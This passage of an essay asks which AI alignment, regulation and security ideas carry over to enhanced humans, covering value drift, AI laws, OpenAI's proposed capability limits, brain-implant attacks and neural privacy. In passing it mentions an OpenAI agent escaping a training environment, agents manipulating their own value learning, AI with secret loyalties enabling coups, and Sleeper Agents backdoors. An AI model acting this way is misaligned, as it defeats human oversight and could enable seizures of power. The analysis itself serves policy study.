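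Small changes are harder to resist than large ones. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But he accepts the same sum for a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, because he still won't hurt anyone and can give the money to charity.

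The original Gandhi would happily take five of these pills and stop. But after five pills, the Gandhi deciding whether to stop has only 95 per cent of the original reluctance, and he would be comfortable with 90 per cent.

Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose the money from each pill is worth 1 to Gandhi, and becoming d points less reluctant than he is now costs him 0.1 × d². For the original Gandhi,

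value of taking n pills = n − 0.1n²

This is highest at five pills. But after each pill, Gandhi measures d from his new level, so the next one always seems worth 0.9 to him, as the first did.

| Pills taken so far | Total value to the original Gandhi | Value of one more pill to the original | Value of one more pill to the Gandhi who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
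| 10 | 0 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| 50 | −200 | −9.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | −900 | – | – |

If Gandhi foresees this and has no way to bind himself, he should refuse the first pill and gain nothing. If he can bind himself to stop at five, he gains 2.5. He must not be able to cancel the commitment later, because he will then want to move the limit to ten. Alexander suggests that Gandhi give a friend his most valuable possessions, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill.

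Gandhi knows what each pill does, but an enhanced person may not notice that a treatment has affected her values. She would do better to set a limit on something measurable, such as the dose or the number of treatments.

### Promises to an earlier self

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar commitment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as gone. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

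His wife may feel that she made her promise to a man who no longer exists, so her husband can't release her from it. But people also change their minds because they learn things. If the peasants were certain to lose the land to moneylenders within a year, her husband might have wanted a different plan even when he was young. To tell learning from value drift, she could ask whether his new reasons would have persuaded him then.

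Doctors sometimes face the same question, because some people with recurring mental illness sign a statement while well, asking for treatment during a later episode even if they refuse it then. An enhanced person could make a similar arrangement with a friend and a doctor.

The wife's test fails if the young man could not have understood the reasons. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some changes are impossible to judge in advance. In her example, you can become a vampire. All your friends who have done it love their new lives, but you can't know what it is like until you try, and it will change what you care about. You can't work out whether it is worth it, because you don't know how much you would value the new life, and your friends now judge it with vampire tastes. Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child. In her view, such a choice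 depends on whether you want to discover who you would become.

This is a real difficulty for someone deciding whether to accept a drastic enhancement. It matters less for alignment, which concerns the effects on everyone else. The neighbours need to know how many people vampires bite, and they can find that out by watching those who have already changed, without knowing what being a vampire feels like. They couldn't do this for the first few volunteers, because there would be no earlier cases to watch.

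### What would people want if they knew more?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extends the wife's test to all of humanity. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, then act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B.

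Other questions take the AI further from the real Fred. Yudkowsky measures this "distance" by how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to Fred. "Spread" is high if he could plausibly develop in several different ways, and "muddle" is high if his wishes contradict each other.

Enhanced people would carry out part of this thought experiment for real. They would know more and think faster, and they could tell everyone else what they had come to want. But they might not have become the people they wished to be, and a small group far ahead of everyone else would not have grown up together with the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky warns against imagining how someone would develop alone in a padded cell.

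One enhanced person also shows only one of the ways people might develop. If eight people developed separately and each had an even chance of rejecting a policy, the chance that all eight would support it is 1 in 256. Their agreement would mean much less if they all had the same teachers, gene edits and AI adviser.

It is also unclear how much the outcome depends on whose wishes the AI extrapolates. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that even a dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably lead to a good world, because most of a dictator's cruelty comes from the need to stay in power. Commenters reply that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake and might still want to after any amount of reflection. The argument is weaker still for enhanced people, because it assumes someone with no rivals left to fear, and enhanced people would still have rivals.

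Armstrong (*Mahatma Armstrong*, 2013) worries that extrapolating human values could resemble the Gandhi's pills thought experiment, in which a series of reasonable steps leads somewhere terrible. People today could demand a veto over the result, but they would also use it to block real moral progress. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

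He suggested giving warnings from a distant future self more weight than instructions, though he later treated this rule as optional. It would be a sensible rule for enhanced people too. A city might delay a dam because an enhanced engineer foresees a danger she can't fully explain, but it should not build one on her unexplained advice. She could misuse the rule to block a rival's dam, so the city should also ask an enhanced engineer with no stake in the outcome.

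### Small steps, ways back and outside checks

As with successive enhanced generations, small steps help only if someone compares each result with the original person, and an outsider should make that comparison. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that an agent still learning its values can have a motive to manipulate the learning process. An enhanced person who needs a panel's approval for her next treatment has a similar motive, so the panel should not include anyone she can reward or punish.

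Reversible changes are safer because people can learn from them. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes that a mind that changes itself should keep an earlier version of itself to examine the new one and undo the change if necessary. Only an emulated person could do this literally, but someone taking an enhancement drug could stop for a month each year and, with colleagues who knew them before they started, review the decisions they made while on it. This would work for a modest enhancement, but after a large one the person might not understand those decisions once off the drug.

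The commenter adds that some version of the person must be able to revise these arrangements, or they will become an empty formality. This is risky because, as in Parfit's example of the Russian, the person who asks for the revision may be the one who has drifted. Requiring agreement from several enhanced people with different backgrounds and treatments would help, because they are less likely to have drifted in the same direction.

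### Verdicts by route

Theory about self-changing agents partly applies to people who use brain-computer interfaces. Engineers can test each new version of a decoder against the last one before trusting it, but they can't test the user's values this way. The theory's practical advice works well for users as long as they can turn the device down or off, and less well if their brains have come to depend on it.

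Theory about self-changing agents also applies in part to people enhanced by drugs or genetics. An adult taking a drug can limit the dose, ask a friend to enforce the limit, and stop taking it. An embryo can't commit to limits beforehand, but geneticists can keep the changes small in each generation and vary them between children. The theorems aren't useful for either group because they require an agent with a fixed utility function whose changes to itself have known effects.

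The theory also applies in part to human-AI teams. AI systems already help build their successors, the situation Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind, but developers can't yet rely on the theorems. The person in the team can keep the previous model running and compare its advice with the new model's. That comparison may not reveal whether the person's own aims have drifted, so somebody who knew the person before should also look at their decisions.

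## Which tests and rules made for AI would still work?

A law can bind an enhanced person even if she ignores friends who think her aims have drifted. Governments have begun to require AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious accidents. Most of these laws apply to software that took an enormous amount of computing to train, so they affect an enhanced person only through the AI she uses.

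### What AI laws apply to

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

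*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by ETO AGORA, defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. Read literally, that could describe a gene-edited child, but the law's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes her. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. At that rate, a brain would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold.

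Implants fall far below the threshold too. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × adjustable numbers in the network × pieces of training data

Training a decoder with a billion parameters once on all 50,000 hours of Neuralink's brain signals, at 50 readings a second, would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold for SB 53 to apply is nearly two million times higher.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same models as California's law and uses the same revenue threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new state office will be able to write further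 rules, but the office oversees AI developers, not fertility clinics or surgeons.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also regulates some AI by its use. Software in a medical device that needs outside assessment counts as high-risk, however small the software is. This would include many implant decoders, although the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The act bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people in ways they can't perceive, and its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as one possible means.

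US export controls apply to chips depending on their performance and destination. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Human enhancement through implants or embryos doesn't need such chips. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should also control exports of brain-computer interfaces.

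| Rule | Gene-edited child | Implant | Team using a cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Only a very large model connected to it | Covers the model's developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Only a very large model connected to it | Covers the model's developer |
| EU AI Act | Not covered | Decoder, as part of a medical device | Covers the developer, and the user for some purposes |
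| US chip controls | Not covered | Not covered | Can limit the computing power available to it |

Suppose five chemists with a subscription to a cloud model can do work that no other laboratory can follow. The two state laws impose duties on the company that trained the model but not on the chemists. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an earlier version of the RAISE Act had no separate rules for ordinary users or for companies that deploy somebody else's model.

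SB 53 does cover teams inside AI companies. A developer's safety plan has to govern how its own staff use its frontier models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. These teams may well be the most capable in the world, because AI companies' researchers often have stronger models than anyone outside.

Anthropic has made a promise that applies more directly to such teams. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making AI more capable. The delay is short, but it restricts what people and the model do together, however much computing the training took.

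### A limit that rises with human ability

Amodei's pledge is about how fast AI improves. On the same day, 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI gets ahead of people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

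OpenAI wants the leading AI companies to agree on two principles. The first is that limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people may loosen as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow". The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

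In its simplest form, the limit is

most capable AI allowed = human ability + permitted lead

Better safety methods increase the permitted lead over humans, while human enhancement raises the level of ability from which that lead is measured. A successful brain implant or gene edit could therefore allow a company to build a more powerful AI, even if its safety research had made no progress.

Suppose the permitted lead is 400 points on the Elo scale, so that a person supervising the strongest permitted AI wins 9 per cent of contests against it. Some people then gain 100 points through enhancement, and the limit on AI rises by 100 too. They still win 9 per cent of contests, because the gap is still 400 points. People who were never enhanced are now 500 points behind and win only 5 per cent, so they would be less safe than before.

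The effect of a limit tied to human ability depends on whose ability counts. If the limit followed the best people alive, a company could raise it by enhancing a few hundred volunteers. If it followed the median person, enhancement would have to reach at least half the population, which would be slower and much fairer. A company that had reached its limit would have a strong reason to argue that the limit should follow the best people.

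It would also have a reason to invest in enhancement. OpenAI has invested in Altman's brain-interface company, Merge Labs, and Altman has backed Preventive, a start-up that hopes to edit embryos to prevent disease. These investments don't show that OpenAI proposed the limits for financial reasons, and funding enhancement could do a lot of good. But a company shouldn't be the one to measure human ability if a higher figure lets it sell a stronger product.

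*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that Musk has backed ways of amplifying the brain to give people a continued advantage. Under OpenAI's principle, people could lose any advantage gained this way, because companies would be allowed to build stronger AI.

Help from AI creates a worse problem. In April 2026, OpenAI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI", according to gentic.news. If the limits used the same yardstick, every improvement in AI would also raise the human ability that AI is compared with. Let a be the AI's lead over a person working alone, and suppose working with the AI gives that person a share k of the lead. With a permitted lead of G over assisted people,

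a ≤ k × a + G, so a ≤ G ÷ (1 − k)

If G is 400 and k is 0.5, the AI can be up to 800 points ahead of an unassisted person. If k is 0.9, it can be up to 4,000 points ahead. If assisted people only match the AI, perhaps by copying its answers, they would add nothing to its work, and there would be no limit on its lead over unassisted people.

Governments could avoid this by comparing AI with unenhanced people who have no AI help. They could then raise the limit only after tests showed that the people responsible for supervising a stronger model could do so. Enhancement would still count if it improved supervision, but not merely because it raised someone's score.

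### Can perplexity measure the lead?

OpenAI wants to track AI's progress partly through perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads the text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

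A lower score is better. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code. That corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. That makes perplexity a reasonable way to track progress, and it is much harder to improve by training for the test than an exam score is. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

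But perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and is much more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later training, including training to reason, so a limit based only on perplexity would have missed it.

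Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that outsiders can't check the scores because they don't have OpenAI's source code. Yudkowsky adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so nobody can say which score would be safe.

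Perplexity is even less suitable for measuring people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next token of ordinary text and found them consistently worse than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, and an enhanced scientist might be no better at predicting tokens than anyone else. Regulators could use perplexity to compare successive models from one company, but they would need another test to measure how far those models are ahead of people.

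Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to measuring such a lead at all, because nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. The essay quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. Brock's objection is a good one against using any single number to compare people with AI, but it doesn't affect OpenAI's proposed first threshold, because evaluators can test whether people notice a model's misbehaviour without defining intelligence.

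The proposal's biggest weakness is that nobody could enforce it yet. Constantin reports that it names no level for the first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. The writer Stephen Downes concluded that OpenAI was saying, in a fancy way, that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI says it stopped work on its strongest models for a while when one of its agents got out of a training environment in September. But that pause was voluntary and did not apply to other companies.

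Faisal notes that the proposal gives governments no role, whereas Amodei published principles for legislation the same day. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. States could then still write rules for human-AI teams that Congress had overlooked.

### Testing a person and an AI together

Safety tests already involve people when the danger is that an AI will help someone do harm. For example, one biological threshold in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework depends on whether a model gives meaningful help to novices who want to create a known threat, compared with novices who have only the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the human baseline from rising with each new model. A limit on superintelligence defined relative to human ability would also need a fixed baseline.

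*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is the best trial of this kind so far. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups did real laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent of its members succeeded, against 55 per cent in the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

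So few people finished that the trial could have missed an important effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI had more than tripled the completion rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025. The result is reassuring about what novices could do with those models, but it is weak evidence about today's models or experienced biologists.

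Testing a model alone can overstate or understate what people can do with it. Language models do very well on written biology questions, yet they gave the novices in Hong's study little detectable help with laboratory work. In Campagner's spinal X-ray study, the human-AI team was 10 points more accurate than the AI alone.

An enhanced person is harder to test than an AI because nobody can copy her. If fresh copies of an AI solve a hard problem in 50 of 100 attempts, its true success rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. A person remembers the problem after the first attempt, so evaluators need a new and equally difficult one each time. If they have four such problems and she solves two, her true rate could be from about 7 to 93 per cent. She could also fail on purpose if passing a threshold would reduce her freedom.

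Evaluators can measure how much an AI adds by comparing the same person's work with and without it, as in METR's trials with programmers. They could test an implant the same way by switching off a function, as long as the user was safe without it, and a drug by giving a placebo on some days. A gene edit is harder to measure because it can't be switched off, so researchers can only compare the child with other people.

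Rules can also regulate dangerous activities and materials instead of abilities. In the United States, people generally need an FBI security check to get access to the most dangerous pathogens, however clever they are and whatever AI they use. Rules like this can be enforced without measuring intelligence, but they work less well against someone able to find a dangerous method that uses only ordinary materials.

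### Rules for implants and drugs

Medical regulators already have much more control over implants than AI regulators have over AI. In the United States, a company generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission before it tests a new brain implant in people, and again before it sells one. The agency weighs the risk to the patient against the expected benefit. This weighing works fairly well for someone who can't speak, because the benefit is large. A healthy volunteer has much less to gain from the same operation, so an enhancement implant would be much harder to justify.

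The FDA approves an implant for a particular medical use, such as helping people with paralysis control a computer. Once the implant is on sale, US doctors may generally use it for other purposes. A surgeon could therefore put an approved speech implant in a healthy person, but the manufacturer couldn't promote that use, and the surgeon would risk a lawsuit if the operation went wrong.

Since 2022, EU law has put non-invasive brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes in its highest-risk class of devices, which requires strict outside assessment. In the United States, modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine are controlled prescription drugs. None of these rules requires regulators to consider what a much more capable user might do to other people.

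### The law on choosing and editing embryos

The rules for embryos vary more, and the strictest ban things that AI law only asks companies to report.

| Place | Choosing embryos by predicted intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal, with no federal approval of the scores | The FDA may not consider applications |
| United Kingdom | Clinics may test only for listed serious conditions | A crime, with up to 10 years in prison |
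| European Union | Depends on national law | EU law bans clinical trials that alter the germ line |
| China | Clinics may test only for medical reasons | A crime, with up to 7 years in prison |

Since 2015, the US Congress has indirectly banned trials of embryos with heritable changes by attaching a condition to the FDA's budget that stops the agency from considering them. The condition needs regular renewal, so Congress could end the ban by leaving it out. Privately funded researchers in many states can still edit embryos in a dish.

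Embryo scores have become easier to sell. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated tests that laboratories develop themselves, and the agency withdrew the rule in September. The US companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offer scores for intelligence, and they don't need to show the FDA that a score predicts differences between siblings.

Some British couples have got around UK restrictions on choosing embryos by genetic score. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that they were asking clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data, which data-protection law entitles them to, and sending it to Herasight. Their clinics may not use the resulting scores to choose an embryo, but the parents know the ranking when they discuss which one to transfer.

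Embryo editing companies are looking for similar gaps. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing might be legal. Preventive says it is studying whether editing can be safe and won't proceed unless it is. In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. China has moved towards tighter supervision, and its new national regulations on clinical research into biomedical technologies took effect in May 2026.

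A national ban on embryo editing can't do much about a child conceived abroad. Inspectors can find a huge data centre by its electricity use, but a laboratory that edits embryos looks much like any other fertility laboratory. Once the child is born, no decent government would restrict her because of her genes. US law forbids most employers from using genetic information in hiring, so an AI company could not lawfully turn her away for being gene-edited.

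The case for these bans rests mostly on the danger to the child. If editing became safe, that argument would weaken, and governments might allow editing before deciding how to deal with people far more able than everyone else. The bans are useful for now because they give governments time to decide.

### Verdicts by route

AI rules only partly apply to brain-computer interfaces. Thresholds based on computing power are useless for decoders, but the EU's medical-device provisions will cover many decoders. Device approval is more useful, and regulators could strengthen it by requiring a separate review before surgeons implant a device in healthy people. Tests of AI assistance carry over well because researchers can compare the same user with the device's functions on and off.

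Current AI rules are of no use for people enhanced by drugs or genetics. Laws on medicines, embryos and dangerous materials matter much more. Tests of AI assistance would also work for drugs, with a placebo as the comparison, but not for gene edits. Any limit on AI that is set relative to people should exclude enhanced people from the baseline, because including even a few could make everyone else less safe.

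Rules made for AI would only partly work for human-AI teams, because they cover the model and its developer but usually not the person instructing the model. Tests of AI assistance would still work fully, since they already measure teams. Regulators should require that these tests include both experts and novices and be repeated as users gain experience, because a team can become more capable after a model's release even if the model doesn't change.

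## Does work on privacy, security and concentrated power carry over?

Regulators learn little from testing a person with an implant if someone can later tamper with the device. An attacker who changed its software could make it misread her commands or stimulate her brain in ways nobody approved. AI researchers have studied similar attacks for more than a decade, and most of what they have learned applies to implants because an implant's decoder is a trained model. Research on who controls powerful AI is harder to transfer, because it assumes AI workers that never refuse an order.

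### Fooling a decoder

An adversarial input is a signal that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. If the model is a linear probe with n weights, changing every reading by ε in the most harmful direction shifts its score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 readings and weights averaging 0.1 in size, changing each reading by 0.02 shifts the score by 2. That can lower the probability of "yes" from 73 to 27 per cent, even though no single reading looks odd.

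Researchers have attacked devices that let people spell words using scalp electrodes. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, describe an attack in which tiny additions to the signal made two common kinds of speller output any character the attackers chose. In another demonstration, radio signals from about three metres away overrode the user's brain signals. If a paralysed patient can communicate only through a speller, an attacker could make her appear to refuse treatment. Implanted electrodes are harder to interfere with, but the phone or computer connected to them has the usual security weaknesses.

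Attackers can also tamper with a decoder before anyone uses it. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) showed that altering a few training recordings can plant a hidden fault. The decoder works normally until a particular signal appears, then gives the attacker's chosen answer, much like the language models in *Sleeper Agents*. *Active Poisoning* (2024) extends the attack to recordings that developers download from public collections and combine with a new user's data, so a developer could build in the fault without knowing it.

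Ordinary testing will probably miss such a fault. If the trigger occurs in one of every million normal inputs, 10,000 tests have a 1 per cent chance of including it. Developers therefore need to know where their recordings came from and whether anyone has changed them. Brain signals drift, so engineers often recalibrate decoders. Bagley and colleagues warn that existing detectors can't tell slow tampering from natural drift.

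### Taking over a stimulator

Devices that write to the brain carry greater risks. *Brainjacking* (Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, 2016) examined what an attacker could do with a deep brain stimulator, which more than 100,000 people had received by then. Without knowing anything about the patient, an attacker might switch the stimulator off, drain its battery or steal the information stored on it. With some medical knowledge, an attacker might worsen the patient's movement, cause pain or weaken impulse control.

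They worried most about attacks that used stimulation as a reward to train a patient's behaviour. Such an attack would require long-term control of the device and some way of watching the patient. They called the overall risk "small but real". By then, researchers had publicly broken into insulin pumps and heart defibrillators but not brain implants. US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly had the wireless link on his defibrillator disabled for fear of assassination.

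Later assessments focus more on network risks, because newer implants connect to phones and receive software updates. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) recommends encryption, strict checks on who can change the software, updates that don't require surgery, and as few network connections as possible. It cites a 2020 survey in which none of seven leading devices encrypted its data. US manufacturers now have to submit cybersecurity information when they apply to sell a new device, so newer products may be more secure.

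Many defences already exist in ordinary computing. An implant can reject software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, and it can run only programs that someone has specifically approved. Bagley and colleagues recommend using such methods now, because defences designed for brain-computer interfaces are still research prototypes.

Security measures also have drawbacks. Encryption uses power, and many patients need surgery to replace an empty battery. A paramedic may also need to adjust a stimulator without waiting for a password. Engineers can avoid some of these problems by building a current limit into the circuit, where no software command can raise it.

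Security measures also determine who controls the device. Schroder and colleagues want implants secured against "biohacking" and against uses that regulators haven't approved. But if only the manufacturer can authorise new software, the user has to accept whatever the company sends, and she can't repair her implant after the company closes.

Requiring approval from both the manufacturer and the user would be better. If an attacker had a 2 per cent chance of stealing the manufacturer's signing key and a 10 per cent chance of tricking the user, the chance of both would be 0.2 per cent, provided the two were independent. The user would also need a backup arrangement in case the manufacturer disappeared.

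### Who may read a brain?

A brain recording that reveals little today may reveal much more to a future decoder. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that identified more than 50 kinds of mental process from brain scans that other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. Companies therefore need to delete recordings early, before they know what the recordings might reveal.

Chile was the first country to put such protection in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the US company Emotiv and then sued over its use of his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. The company had argued that the data was anonymous, but that is a weak defence because brain recordings can be distinctive enough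 to identify a person without a name.

Colorado and California passed the first US state laws on neural data in 2024, and Connecticut and Montana have also acted, according to Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act*. The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of brain data case by case, according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, but the agency can't regulate medical devices.

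| Rule | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Protects brain activity and information from it | In force since 2021 |
| Colorado's privacy law | Requires consent to use neural data for identifying people | In force since 2024 |
| California's consumer privacy law | Treats neural data as sensitive and lets people limit its use | In force since 2025 |
| California's AB 1883 | Bars employers from using AI tools to collect neural data | Signed in September 2026 |
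| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology | Asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought | Adopted in November 2025, not binding |
| US MIND Act | Would order a study of neural data and guidance for federal agencies | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |

According to Inside Privacy, the MIND Act would make the FTC study existing law and recommend further regulation. The Act would not itself give anyone new rights over their brain data. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

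California's new employment law is more direct. HR Dive reports that the bill legislators passed also bans AI tools that monitor an individual employee's emotional state, but it allows workplace surveillance for safety and exempts some work on military and space products. The penalty is $500 per violation, which may not deter a large company.

### Safety monitoring and mental privacy

AI safety researchers want to monitor as much of a model's reasoning as they can, and few people object on the model's behalf. Monitoring enhanced people this way would violate the rights these laws protect. A United Nations report from October 2026 calls for a ban on coercive uses of neurotechnology, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). The report also warns that recordings from a gaming headset could become evidence against the wearer in court.

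Brain monitoring isn't accurate enough to justify overriding that right. In the earlier example, only about one in 12 of the people a scan flagged was dangerous. Bagley and colleagues know of no well-validated way to measure abnormal thinking for security purposes. They add that such a monitor could itself violate the user's privacy and become a target for attackers.

Making monitoring voluntary would help only if people could refuse without serious consequences. Suppose a laboratory offers its best jobs to enhanced scientists who let it record their brains. The scientists least worried about what the recordings would show accept first, so the laboratory becomes more suspicious of everyone else. Eventually even people with nothing to hide feel they have to agree. A ban on collecting the data, like California's, removes this pressure.

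A better approach is to monitor what leaves the implant. If a scientist uses one to order DNA, the supplier can check and record the order without seeing any brain signals. The implant can also look for signs of tampering and then delete the recordings. This approach can't catch a harmful plan before the person acts on it. If one action could cause a catastrophe, controlling access to dangerous materials is a better safeguard than trying to read everyone's intentions.

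The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) favours laws based on what people do with brain data, partly to protect basic research. Such a law could allow an implant to use brain signals to check for tampering but forbid an employer from using the same signals to judge loyalty.

Solove (2026) argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting neural data alone is not enough. An employer might infer much the same things from someone's voice, typing and eye movements as from neural data, and California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from nonneural information. Rules about how data is used would close that gap if they covered every kind of data that reveals a person's mental state.

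### Would a coup still need many helpers?

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who are willing to carry out orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. It identifies three dangers. Leaders might deploy AI that is loyal only to them, someone might build secret loyalties into AI that others rely on, or a small group might get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development and hacking.

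Enhanced people are less useful to a plotter than AI, because each of them can refuse or alert the police. If a coup needs N helpers and each has an independent probability p of doing so, then

chance that nobody refuses or reports it = (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 1,000 helpers has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the plot, the plotters have about one chance in 23,000 of succeeding. But if enhancement lets each helper do the work of 100 people, the plotters need only ten helpers, and their chance of success rises to about 90 per cent. The check weakens even though every helper still has a conscience. The calculation could also understate the danger, because ten people who trained together and trust each other may make the same choice.

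Some jobs would still need many people. A brilliant strategist can't guard a hundred government buildings at once, and ordinary soldiers can refuse to guard them. Exclusive access to robots or AI would remove the need for those soldiers, so the danger is greatest when a few enhanced people also control advanced AI.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, sharing the strongest systems among several groups, and buying government systems from more than one supplier. These measures also make sense for implants. If all of a government's officers had implants from the same company, that company, or anyone who hacked it, would have access to all of them. Auditors could inspect the implants' software for hidden commands but not the officers' brains for divided loyalties.

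### Would everyone else still matter?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a coup. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. These needs give ordinary people influence even over institutions that don't care about them. As AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to serve people. Companies that profit from AI can then use their wealth to win favourable laws, which speeds up the change.

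The same thing could happen in a milder form with enhanced people. Suppose 1 per cent of workers become 100 times as productive as everyone else. They would produce about half of all output, and a government that taxed output evenly would get about half its revenue from them. The government would have a strong reason to listen to that 1 per cent, but it would still need the revenue from everyone else. If AI produced almost everything, the government would hardly need anyone's work.

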